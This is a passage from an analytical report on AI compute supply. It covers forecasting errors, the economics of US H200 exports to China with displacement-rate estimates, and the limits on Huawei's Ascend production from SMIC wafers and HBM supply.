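Inventories create a similar problem. Epoch AI estimates chip production partly from the value of Nvidia's unsold stock, which it would normally convert into a number of Blackwells. That stock included H200s that Nvidia was probably holding for China, so Epoch AI first subtracts their cost, about $2.4 billion, from the $8.8 billion of finished goods. For AMD, Epoch AI ignores unfinished chips because they appear in the next quarter's sales. It also leaves out some AMD chips sold in late 2025 because it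 had already counted them when export controls blocked their sale and AMD wrote them down.

### Treating today's bottleneck as permanent

The opposite error is to assume that the tightest input stays at its present level. If CoWoS capacity stayed at 100,000 wafers a month and moved freely to Rubin, it would produce about 100 million H100-equivalents a year in 2027 and 2028. That is 15% below the projection for 2027 and 34% below it for 2028.

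| Year | Free movement to Rubin | B300s and Rubins added together | Packaging frozen | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 117 | 161 (+38%) | 100 (−15%) | 138 (+18%) |
| 2028 | 150 | 208 (+38%) | 100 (−34%) | 138 (−9%) |

The figures are again in millions of H100-equivalents. Double counting inflates the totals for both years by the same proportion, while the error from freezing the bottleneck grows each year. A forecaster who makes both errors comes within 10% of the projection for 2028, so an accurate total does not prove that the method was sound.

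For forecasts up to about a year ahead, double counting inputs is the larger risk. The inputs for chips that will sell in the next few months are already in production, so today's bottleneck is a good guide to supply, but two generations usually share it. Forecasters at this range should set one total for each input and subtract what every chip uses from it, as in the fixed-proportions model.

Both errors are large in forecasts one to three years ahead. Much of the capacity for this period is already under construction, so forecasters can use announced plans instead of assuming today's figures stay constant. Chiam and colleagues point out that TSMC's capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025, almost three years after the AI build-out began. Much of the capacity from that spending will arrive in 2027 and 2028, so output in 2026 doesn't reflect it.

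Designers can also change what they build within this period. Google shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their total compute doubled because Google moved to more powerful chips, raising the average compute per chip by about a fifth. Nvidia's reported move to shorter memory stacks is another example. A forecaster who assumes each chip's needs will stay at today's level will miss both kinds of change.

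Double counting matters much less in forecasts more than three years ahead, because few of today's chips will still be in production by then. Forecasters instead have to estimate how far investment can expand the industry's total capacity and how much of that capacity AI can take. The industry association SEMI expects advanced chipmaking capacity to grow by 69% through 2028 (I-Connect007, *SEMI Forecasts 69% Growth in Advanced Chipmaking Capacity Through 2028*). If the starting year is 2024, as it is for the equipment spending in the same forecast, that is about 14% a year. AI compute can grow faster than that only through better chips or a larger share of the wafers.

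Investment takes longer to relieve each successive shortage. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* explains that AI companies once only had to rent chips, but further growth requires new data centres and fabs, which take much longer to build. Similarly, the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* judges that supply chain bottlenecks have made the steepest near-term growth in data centres' electricity use less likely, but that investment to relieve them could push demand higher after 2030. The same shortage can therefore justify a lower forecast for 2028 and a higher one for the early 2030s.

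## Does a chip sold to China cost an American buyer a chip?

A forecast of total supply doesn't settle which buyers get the chips. The US debate over this has centred on Nvidia's H200, the last and best chip of its Hopper generation. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow its sale to China if the US government received a 25% fee, according to a law-firm summary on JD Supra. Supporters of the sales say the H200 is an older product made with capacity that American customers no longer need. Opponents say its wafers, memory and packaging could go into better chips for American buyers. Which side is right depends on which input is in short supply, and that changed several times in 2025 and 2026.

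### The arguments for and against selling

The supporters' best evidence is sales figures. IFP reports that combined sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 127,000 a year later and 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia then had about 700,000 H200s in stock.

Nvidia's executives have mostly argued about markets rather than capacity. Jensen Huang, then chief executive, said in NVIDIA's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that China's AI "moves on with or without US chips", so the question was whether it would run on American platforms. In April 2026 he told a podcaster that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls,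 said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". These arguments could hold even if every exported chip left American buyers with one fewer, so they don't answer the critics' point about capacity.

IFP's March 2026 analysis, the critics' fullest case, found only "weak public evidence" that exporting H200s already in stock would take chips from US customers. It found strong evidence that exporting newly made H200s would, because they share inputs with newer chips, those inputs were sold out, and American customers would have taken the newer chips. IFP concluded that "the United States loses more computing power than China gains" from each H200 exported. The consultancy TechInsights had reached a similar view in December in *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025), which put potential Chinese demand at $40–50 billion and said it "competes directly with existing customers".

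### What the January 2026 rule requires

BIS put the policy into effect on 15 January. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200's TPP is about 16,000. Officials had presumed that they would refuse licences for such chips, but they now judge each application from a US exporter individually. The applicant has to certify, with supporting data, that:

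- the exports will not delay any existing or new order from a customer in the United States for any of the applicant's advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times;
- the exports will not divert foundry capacity, anywhere in the world, that would otherwise make similar or more advanced chips for users in the United States;
- the total TPP of the product sent to China will not exceed half of the total shipped to US customers for use in the United States since the product's launch.

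An independent American laboratory also has to test samples of each shipment in the United States. Chips made in Taiwan therefore have to enter the country before they go to China, and the government collects its 25% as an import tariff.

Read literally, the foundry condition allows no displacement. IFP points out that it also covers more than AI chips, because phone processors and some memory fall under the legal definition of advanced chips. But the rule gives no method for judging whether an export diverts capacity. Nvidia can report its own orders and lead times, but it can't know what TSMC or SK Hynix would do with capacity that Nvidia gave up. IFP therefore suggests that BIS ask the manufacturers.

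The cap on volume is easier to calculate. IFP assumes that half of the 4.3 million Hoppers sold by the end of 2025 were H200s and that 75% of those went to the United States. The cap is half of that US total, or about 790,000 chips. Allowing for errors in the sales data and for AMD's eligible chip, the MI325X, IFP estimates that the cap is at most about 1 million.

### The displacement rate in four cases

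The displacement rate is the compute that domestic buyers lose for each unit of compute exported. At zero, exports cost American buyers nothing. Above one, they lose more than China gains. Three factors determine it:

d = s × (1 − e) × r

Here r is the compute that the exported chip's inputs would have produced in another chip, divided by the exported chip's own compute. The share of the extra demand that suppliers meet with extra output is e, and s is the share of the other chips that would have gone to American buyers. The estimates below set s to 0.75, because IFP estimates that about 75% of the world's AI compute is in the United States. They also set e to zero, following IFP's assumption that suppliers can't add output. That assumption is roughly right for a few months, when suppliers have already sold everything they can make, but too pessimistic over several years.

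For chips already in stock, r is one, because an American customer would get the same chip. The rate then depends on the share of these chips that American customers would have bought. At the pace of late 2025, Nvidia would have sold about 92,000 Hoppers in a year, or 13% of its stock of 700,000. Three quarters of the 92,000 would have gone to US buyers, which gives a rate of 0.1. If customers outside China would eventually have bought the whole stock, the rate would be 0.75.

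The higher figure became more plausible during 2026 as rents for Hoppers rose. American demand for the chips also depended on price. Chinese buyers reportedly paid about $27,000 per H200, while online prices in the United States were $30,000–34,000 and some large customers could pay as little as $17,000–19,000. Buyers who could get the lowest prices had little reason to pay $27,000, but a smaller company facing the online price might have been willing to.

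For spare older capacity, the rate is zero if production of newer chips is limited by something the H200 doesn't use. The H200 shares N5-family wafers and HBM3E with Blackwell, but its packaging is CoWoS-S and Blackwell's is CoWoS-L. If CoWoS-L limits Blackwell output, cancelling H200s frees wafers and memory that Nvidia can't package. This is the strongest version of the sellers' case. It fitted mid-2025 fairly well, when CoWoS-S output was piling up, and it may have fitted July 2026, when TSMC said that packaging was limiting its customers. It gets weaker with time, because TSMC can convert CoWoS-S lines and Google can use them as they are for its TPU v7.

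IFP's main estimate assumes HBM is the binding constraint. An H200 has six HBM3E stacks and a B200 has eight of the same kind, so the memory in 100,000 H200s is enough for 75,000 B200s. Since a B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H200, r is 1.7. IFP presents this as the maximum trade-off.

However, the figure also holds only if Nvidia can get more logic wafers. The 75,000 B200s need 150,000 dies, while cancelling 100,000 H200s frees wafer space for only 100,000 dies of about the same size. IFP reports that TSMC's N5 lines were fully booked for at least the first half of 2026. If Nvidia can get neither more wafers nor more memory, it can make only 50,000 B200s, and r falls to 1.14. With s at 0.75, the displacement rate is 1.3 if only memory is short and 0.85 if wafers are short too.

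The choice of replacement chip also matters. A B300 has the same 8-bit speed as a B200 but 50% more memory, so one H200 uses enough memory for only half a B300. It also uses enough wafer space for half, so r is about 1.14 whether memory or wafer space is short. IFP estimates that each unit of compute exported as H200s displaces nearly two units of compute from AMD's MI355X or Amazon's Trainium3, and up to 2.6 from Microsoft's Maia 200. Those losses would occur only if Nvidia obtained extra memory or packaging for its H200s that would otherwise have gone to its rivals.

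The last case is N5 tools that TSMC could convert to N3. At the illustrative conversion rate used earlier, the capacity needed to make one N5 wafer could produce 70 petaFLOP/s of H200s or 205 petaFLOP/s of Rubins, so r is 2.9 and the displacement rate is 2.2. In 16-bit arithmetic, the displacement rate is only 1.0.

These are probably overestimates. If each N3 wafer supports 6.4 Rubins, as SemiAnalysis' whole-system figure implies, r falls to about 1.1, or somewhat more if the H200's supporting chips also get a discount. Conversion also takes several quarters, so Rubin buyers would not be affected at first. H200 orders are probably too small to affect TSMC's decision. One million H200s need about 29,000 N5 wafers, or 2,400 a month if Nvidia spreads the orders over a year. That is little more than 1% of N5 capacity, which the earlier estimates put at roughly 190,000 wafers a month.

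The losses in these cases can't simply be added together. A replacement Blackwell needs both memory and wafers, so an H200 that uses some of each doesn't deprive American buyers of one Blackwell for the memory and another for the wafer.

### The H20 write-down of 2025

In April 2025 the US government restricted exports of the H20, the slowed-down Hopper chip Nvidia made for China, without a grace period for selling existing stock. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion worth that quarter. It couldn't ship another $2.5 billion worth and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter.

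Nvidia also took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments. It had expected a $5.5 billion charge, according to Fortune (2025). Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, said the charge was smaller because Nvidia was "able to reuse certain materials". The reuse therefore saved about $1 billion, or 18% of the expected charge, though it may have saved somewhat more if the first estimate already allowed for some reuse. Kress did not say which materials Nvidia reused.

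The size of the charge suggests that much of it was for chips Nvidia hadn't built yet. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had built 600,000–700,000 H20s, so $4.5 billion would be about $7,000 per chip, twice Epoch AI's estimate of the component cost of an H200. The rest of the charge was probably for parts and manufacturing that Nvidia had ordered. Such orders are the easiest to redirect, because a memory stack can go into another chip until it is packaged. Finished H20s couldn't be redirected. Kress said the chip "does not have a market outside of China", and Huang described the stock as impossible to sell or repurpose.

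The ban therefore gave American buyers little or no compute from the finished H20s. It freed capacity for later production, but the H20 used CoWoS-S packaging, which was soon in surplus. The sellers' view of older capacity was probably roughly right for the first few months after the ban.

Slowing a chip down for export also raises its displacement rate. TechInsights lists the H20 at 296 trillion operations per second, which appears to be a dense 8-bit figure, while IFP gives the H200 1,979 trillion, or 6.7 times as much. (TechInsights calculates a gap of 13 times because its H200 figure includes the sparse speedup.) An H20 still takes up a large Hopper die and a packaging slot. If it displaces half a B200, as an H200 does when wafers are short, each unit of compute exported as H20s displaces about 5.7 units for American buyers, compared with 0.85 for H200s. The figure would be lower if Nvidia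 made some H20s from dies with too many faults for an H100. But a performance limit that protects America's lead over China can still use scarce wafers inefficiently.

### The H200 in 2026

Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s by January 2026, well above both Nvidia's stock and IFP's estimate of the cap. Nvidia restarted production and made about 250,000 by early March. It then reportedly stopped while waiting for Beijing to approve imports, and moved the capacity to Rubin. A few weeks later, Huang said H200 production was starting again.

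The switch to Rubin is weaker evidence that the H200 and Rubin compete than IFP suggests by calling it "direct evidence". TSMC and the memory makers can't switch H200 lines to Rubin's wafers, memory and packaging within weeks. TSMC lets customers reserve capacity long before they choose the product, so Nvidia more likely changed what it planned to order with capacity it had already booked. The switch shows that Nvidia preferred Rubins when it had to choose, but it probably gave American customers few extra Rubins that spring.

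Nvidia had also moved packaging for the Chinese orders away from TSMC. Industry sources cited by IFP say that Amkor handled most of it under an agreement to use TSMC's CoWoS technology. This leaves more of TSMC's own lines for newer chips, which lowers the displacement rate when packaging is short. The size of the reduction depends on whether Amkor could have packaged other chips for American buyers instead, and its capacity for this work is not public. The Chinese orders still use the same amount of memory and logic wafers.

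Beijing then limited sales more than Washington did. By May the United States had licensed sales to about ten Chinese companies, but China's planning agency required separate approval for each purchase. In August ByteDance and Tencent each received roughly 10,000 H200s, the first significant deliveries, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, which cites the Financial Times. Nvidia was then reportedly holding about 500,000 H200s built largely for China. The H200s it shipped in the quarter to 26 July brought in less than 1% of its $89 billion in data-centre revenue, according to Stan (2026), *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*.

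Sales rose in the following quarter, but most of the chips still did not reach their buyers. On 6 November, AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) carried a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong. On 17 November Kress, interim chief executive since Huang's resignation, told analysts that "we are no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter to 25 October, and its forecast for the next quarter included none. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

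Nvidia may have stopped selling AI chips to China for several reasons. Beijing was refusing large imports, Nvidia could sell more Rubin chips than it could make, and its board had just set up a committee on export controls and national security. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes the company's new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace".

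At $27,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 90,000 H200s. At a displacement rate of about one, American buyers lost roughly 90,000 H100-equivalents to those sales, less than 0.5% of what they probably received in 2026. They lost more to production for sales that didn't happen. The 250,000 H200s that Nvidia made in early 2026 used enough memory for about 190,000 B200s and enough wafer space for 125,000. Many of those H200s are probably in Hong Kong, where neither American nor mainland Chinese companies are using them.

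### What a ban or a sale costs

If Nvidia exports 1 million H200s, near the top of IFP's range for the cap, China gains 1 million H100-equivalents. At $27,000 a chip, Nvidia earns $27 billion, or about $20 billion if it absorbs the 25% tariff. The table uses the estimates to compare what American buyers lose if the exports go ahead with what Nvidia loses if the government bans them.

| Case | Displacement rate | Compute lost to US buyers if exports go ahead (million H100-equivalents) | Revenue lost to Nvidia under a ban |
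|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in stock | 0.1–0.75 | 0.1–0.75 | $18 billion at the low rate, $2 billion at the high one |
| Spare older capacity | 0 | 0 | $20 billion |
| Only HBM short | 1.3 | 1.3 | None if a B200 sells for over $27,000 |
| HBM and N5 wafers short | 0.85 | 0.85 | None if a B200 sells for over $40,500 |
| N5 tools converted to N3 | 2.2 (1.0 in 16-bit) | 2.2 | None, after several quarters, if a Rubin sells for over $60,000 |

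For chips in stock, the calculation assumes that Nvidia resells H200s elsewhere for $18,000 each, the middle of the low prices IFP reports. After the tariff, a sale to China brings in only about $2,000 more per chip. The last three rows give the prices at which the replacement chips would bring in as much revenue as the H200s.

The more that exports to China reduce the supply of chips to American buyers, the less revenue Nvidia loses from a ban, because it can use the same inputs to make chips it sells at home. If exports displace no American sales, a ban loses Nvidia all the revenue from China and gives American buyers no additional chips. Critics who use a high displacement rate should therefore expect a ban to reduce Nvidia's revenue only slightly, and an industry estimate that counts every lost Chinese sale as lost revenue is correct only if the displacement rate is zero.

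Nvidia's statements in 2026 fit a positive rate better. In August Huang said that growth without supply limits "would be a lot higher". ServerNews' *NVIDIA больше не будет продавать Китаю ускорители H200* (2026) reports that Kress said in November that unmet demand for products such as Rubin meant that new export rules would not affect total revenue. If that is right, other buyers take the chips that Nvidia doesn't sell to China, or chips made with the same capacity.

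American buyers' losses are modest in all of these cases. The world's stock probably grew by about 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026, of which US buyers would get about 22 million, assuming IFP's 75% share. Losing 1.3 million would reduce their supply for the year by 6%. The same exports matter far more for China, since IFP estimates that they would provide about four times the computing power that Chinese factories could make in the year. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, objects for this reason, warning that looser controls on the H200 could significantly erode America's advantage. That objection would still apply if the H200 used only spare capacity and displaced no American chips.

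### Lost sales and later investment

Estimates of the revenue at stake vary widely. In May 2025 Nvidia expected the Chinese market for AI accelerators to grow to nearly $50 billion. According to ServerNews, the investment bank Jefferies forecast in November 2026 that new US rules would reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion the following year. Those rules bar advanced American chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely, so the forecast covers far more than the H200.

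Chinese purchases have been much smaller than $50 billion when Washington allowed them. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter ending October 2025 because large orders never came, according to VectorShift's summary of its earnings call. Its highest quarterly sales of licensed H200s were $2.4 billion. Attributing the whole $50 billion to US controls therefore leaves out Beijing's own limits.

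Nvidia doesn't appear to be short of money for research or new capacity, though critics of the controls also argue that lost sales leave less for both. In the quarter it sold $2.4 billion of Hoppers to China, Nvidia earned $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue. It also returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, almost twelve times its licensed sales to China, according to Hartware's *NVIDIA Announces Financial Results for Third Quarter Fiscal 2027* (2026), which reprints the company's statement. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reported that Nvidia's commitments had risen to $390 billion, although its forecast for the next quarter assumed no revenue from data-centre chips in China. Cleanrooms, tools and memory limit its output for now, and extra revenue can't speed up their supply much.

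This would change if the shortage ended. Nvidia would then have no queue of other buyers to replace lost Chinese sales, so losing them could reduce its orders to TSMC and the memory makers. American buyers would also lose little from exports, because suppliers would have spare capacity.

Chinese demand could lead suppliers to build more capacity over several years, but they are unlikely to build much on the strength of Chinese orders for the H200. New fabs take years to pay for themselves, and memory makers now ask customers for five-year agreements and deposits. The H200 orders depended on licences from Washington and import approvals from Beijing, and either government could end them within a quarter. If suppliers did meet a third of the extra demand with new output, the displacement rate when both HBM and wafers are short would fall from 0.85 to about 0.57.

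## How far can China make up for missing chips with older technology?

Chinese companies received few H200s in 2026, so they relied more on accelerators designed in China, mainly Huawei's Ascend chips. US rules stop Huawei from using TSMC, and export controls stop SMIC, China's largest foundry, from buying EUV machines. SMIC therefore makes Ascend dies with older machines, and it can probably make about as many as Huawei can currently use. Foreign HBM has been much harder to replace. Forecasters disagree about Chinese compute under the controls mainly because they treat the HBM shortfall differently.

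### Making 7 nm chips without EUV

SMIC exposes each fine layer several times with its older machines, a method called multipatterning. Every exposure takes machine time, needs its own deposition and etching steps, and has to line up with the ones before it. Each extra step can also ruin a die. Suppose TSMC prints 14 of a chip's layers with one EUV exposure each, and SMIC needs four exposures for each of those layers. SMIC then makes 56 exposures where TSMC makes 14.

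According to Epoch AI, SMIC's densest process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Rubin. N+3's successor should be only about 20% denser. A teardown of a Huawei phone processor made on N+3 found higher density than before but still much worse efficiency than foreign rivals (Lee, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*).

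Huawei has shrunk its dies to lose fewer of them to defects. Its 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, and its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400 mm² each. Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* describes a snippet of a bank report, posted on social media, that put SMIC's yield on AI chips at 30% by the end of 2025. If defects fall evenly across the wafer, a 30% yield on the larger die implies about 49% on the smaller one. A wafer has room for about 80 of the larger dies or 143 of the smaller, so at those yields it supplies enough good dies for 12 910Cs or 35 950s.

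Each 950 has about half the 8-bit speed of an H100, while Epoch AI's totals imply about 0.8 H100-equivalents for a 910C. Even so, the 950's smaller dies give about 1.8 times as much compute per wafer. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) describes the same strategy of combining more SMIC wafers with smaller dies and advanced packaging. The 30% yield is weakly sourced, and the real figure could be lower. In an Epoch AI example, a 137 mm² phone die yields 70%, and at that defect rate a 910C die would yield about 18%.

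### How many advanced wafers China makes

Published estimates of China's advanced wafer output differ by more than a factor of two. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) reports figures from the newspaper Nikkei, and Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* reports figures from the bank UBS. SemiAnalysis published its own estimates in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, from heise online, covers Hua Hong, the country's second-largest foundry.

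| Estimate | What it covers | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| Nikkei, February 2026 | All 7 nm and 5 nm-class output in China | Under 20,000 |
| SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below | 45,000 at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 |
| UBS, early 2026 | Capacity at 22/28 nm and below | 30,000–50,000 in 2025 |
| Morgan Stanley, 2025 | SMIC wafers for AI chips, mostly Ascends | 7,000 |
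| heise online, 2026 | Hua Hong's new 7 nm line | Several thousand by the end of 2026 |

The estimates probably disagree partly because some count installed tools and others count working production lines. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told investors that the company had bought some key equipment early but might not yet have the machines that go with it, so those tools might not form production lines in 2026. Counting SMIC's tools would therefore give a higher figure than counting its wafers. Tom's Hardware reads the UBS figure as the total capacity of these fabs, which would put 7 nm output well below SemiAnalysis's figure, but UBS's wording could also refer to capacity added in a year.

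Nikkei's sources say China wants to reach 100,000 wafers a month within one to two years and to add another 500,000 by 2030. The missing tools make even the nearer target doubtful. Several Huawei-linked fabs are also preparing for advanced production, but one, PengXinWei, mainly hosts research and pilot lines, and another, Dongguan Guangmao, is still working towards processes beyond 10 nm. Patel and colleagues mentioned reports that Huawei's fabs together could outproduce SMIC in 2026, but that forecast now looks premature.

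SMIC could also shift wafers from phone processors to AI chips, as TSMC can at N3. Patel and colleagues note that Chinese phone makers other than Huawei still buy processors made by TSMC, so China wouldn't run out of phones. But Huawei would have to share SMIC's capacity with other chipmakers. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes limited 7nm capacity as a more immediate obstacle to replacing Nvidia than chip design, but doesn't compare it with memory as an obstacle.

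### The HBM stockpile

On 2 December 2024 the US government announced controls on HBM exports to China, with full compliance due on 31 December. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to Chinese customers that month, worth about $1.4 billion. Patel and colleagues give the same figure for the period between announcement and enforcement, so the two estimates are probably not independent. Patel and colleagues also estimate that China bought 13 million stacks in total, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung.

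Thirteen million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs, which use eight each. Epoch AI calculates what was left at the start of 2026:

- Huawei received about 80% of the stacks, or 10.4 million.
- It had used about 7.6 million of them by the end of 2025, for roughly 300,000 Ascend 910Bs (an older chip with four stacks) and 610,000 910Cs. This allows for a packaging yield of 80%.
- The remaining 2.8 million stacks were enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

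Epoch AI adds another 150,000 910Cs because it estimates that smuggled memory met part of Huawei's needs in 2025, leaving more of the stockpile. The smuggling estimate is speculative because it rests on unusual revenue at two of Samsung's distributors. Even with the addition, Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

Huawei also had a stockpile of logic dies. TSMC made about 2.9 million Ascend dies for it in violation of the export controls, according to Patel and colleagues, who expected the stockpile to run out by mid-2026. Output in 2024 and 2025 is therefore weak evidence of what China can make in its own factories.

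### CXMT's progress with HBM

China's main hope for replacing foreign HBM is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the country's largest DRAM maker. Patel and colleagues put its capacity at about 250,000 wafers a month in 2025, but CXMT had not yet installed the tools to convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM. It can still buy equipment for HBM's vertical connections from Japanese suppliers. SemiAnalysis's figures, cited by Epoch AI, show CXMT's HBM capacity growing from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028.

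Reports from 2026 disagree about CXMT's progress with high-bandwidth memory. Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* carried a South Korean report that CXMT was still testing HBM3, a generation behind HBM3E, and was unlikely to mass-produce it that year. In August, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was already making HBM3E in small quantities. TrendForce relays that the chip designers Cambricon and T-Head (part of Alibaba) were testing it and that CXMT planned a large expansion in 2027. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) reported that CXMT decided in October to begin production although only 20–30% of its output was usable.

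These yields are low but don't rule out Epoch AI's forecast that CXMT and a smaller maker, XMC, would supply enough HBM for 240,000 Ascends in 2026. Those chips need about 1.2 million good stacks. With five months between wafer and finished chip, SemiAnalysis's capacity figures imply that CXMT started roughly 100,000 HBM wafers in time for 2026. If each wafer holds about 520 dies and CXMT stacks them eight high, that is 6.5 million stacks before losses. On Epoch AI's assumptions, Huawei's share of CXMT's and XMC's output is about 5.5 million stacks before losses, so a yield of about 22% would be enough.

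But the forecast also requires CXMT to have been running thousands of HBM wafers a month since early 2026, which is hard to reconcile with reports of small quantities in August, so the 240,000 is probably too high. From 2027, yield will matter as much as capacity, because raising it from 25% to 50% would double the number of stacks without diverting more wafers from ordinary DRAM.

### Which input limits Huawei?

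Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and matches each type of chip to a source of memory. The table shows Epoch's figures converted into H100-equivalents.

| Memory | Chip | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably made by CXMT | 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Remaining stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 |
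| HBM from CXMT and XMC | 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Chinese HBM supports only 14% of the compute. Without it, the total would fall from about 880,000 H100-equivalents to about 760,000. The largest row in the table is the 950PR, Huawei's workaround for scarce HBM. It has the same logic dies as the 950DT, but its memory appears to be closer to the kind in phones, with 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth instead of the 950DT's 4 TB/s. Like Nvidia's Rubin CPX, the 950PR is meant for reading prompts, which saves HBM for chips that write answers.

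Logic wafers are less likely to be the limit. At the yields above, and if 20% of packages also fail, 1.5 million Ascends need about 83,000 SMIC wafers, or 7,000 a month, and fewer if Huawei still has dies from TSMC. That is about a third of Nikkei's figure for the whole country. If only 18% of 910C dies work, Huawei needs about 11,000 wafers a month, more than half of Nikkei's figure. Huawei also needs wafers for phones, and other chipmakers need them too, so on the lowest estimates logic wafers could also limit Huawei. A larger supply of slower memory would make this more likely, since each additional 950PR needs wafers but no HBM.

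China's requests in trade talks suggest that memory has been the tighter constraint. According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese officials asked Washington in 2025 to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography tools or access to TSMC. Packaging seems less likely to be the limit, because companies such as JCET and Tongfu have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades.

### Linking many weaker chips

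Huawei tries to make up for slower chips by building large systems such as the CloudMatrix 384, which joins 384 Ascend 910Cs in 16 racks. Every chip can send data to any other at 400 GB/s. On paper, the system provides about 300 H100-equivalents, compared with 180 for a rack of 72 Blackwells, but it uses more than five times as many chips.

Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is due in the last quarter of 2026 and joins up to 8,192 chips. It provides about 4,100 H100-equivalents, the same as 23 Blackwell racks. A network that let all of these chips communicate at full speed at once would be too large to build, so Huawei arranges them in layers, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod, and eight pods in the system. Each chip can send 1 TB/s into the network, but data going to a distant pod shares links with other traffic. Huawei has not published measurements of how much this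 slows the system.

The layers matter less for some workloads. Spreading a mixture-of-experts model across more chips, as Blackwell racks do, sends many messages between chips, but Huawei says 96% of these messages are only two bytes long, so the bandwidth of each link matters little. The SuperPoD is most likely to compete with Nvidia in serving such models.

The optical links and extra switches in these systems use electricity, take up space and fail more often than a single rack's copper cables. Epoch AI gives no wattage for the systems, so any power comparison is rough. Based on the 50-megawatt example used earlier, a site running B300s needs about 0.83 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. To match that, an Ascend 950 would have to draw no more than about 0.42 kilowatts, including its share of networking and cooling. Large AI chips usually draw more than that by themselves. China can probably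 handle the extra consumption better than most countries because it generates plenty of electricity, so weak chips are less of a disadvantage there than at an American site short of power.

Linking chips together doesn't solve the chip shortage. All the 950s that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would fill about 130 SuperPoDs, and the 950DTs alone would fill 39. McGuire calculated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei could build about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, even on very generous assumptions about its output, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 racks.

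### Sold out, but not a full replacement

*Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reports that Huawei had sold all its 910Cs by August 2026, but domestic chips still could not fully replace the H200. TrendForce, citing Reuters, reports that prices have also risen since the start of the year, from about 60,000 yuan to more than 80,000 for the 950PR and from about 90,000 to more than 110,000 for the 910C.

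At seven yuan to the dollar, these prices come to about $23,000 per H100-equivalent for the 950PR and $20,000 for the 910C. Even in a shortage, that is 15–25% less for the same rated compute than the roughly $27,000 Chinese buyers reportedly paid for an H200. One would expect this gap if Ascends were useful but worse substitutes for Nvidia chips, but the prices come from different months and may cover different equipment.

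Some of the drawbacks are in software. Researchers at DeepSeek found that a 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100, according to McGuire, although its rated speed is about 80% of the H100's. DeepSeek also tried to train a model on Ascends and went back to Nvidia after Huawei's own engineers could not complete a run. Huawei's software may improve as more Chinese developers have to use it. Sales alone are weak evidence of improvement, because Beijing was holding up H200 imports at the time and customers had few other choices.

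### What estimates of Chinese compute assume

Two forecasts of Ascend output in 2026 differ by a factor of five, but they nearly agree on how many chips China's own HBM can support. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000–300,000 910Cs. A year later, Epoch AI estimated 240,000 950DTs. The other 1.26 million chips in Epoch AI's total depend on slower memory, the stockpile and smuggling. Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile to run out by the end of 2025, assumed no smuggling and judged slower memory unsuitable for leading models. Their forecast, which allowed for almost no substitution, was too low mainly because Huawei redesigned a chip around the memory it could get.

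Patel and colleagues also estimated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it could pair every advanced die from SMIC with HBM. That would be about 4 million H100-equivalents, or 17% of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. With domestic HBM alone, Patel and colleagues forecast about 1%.

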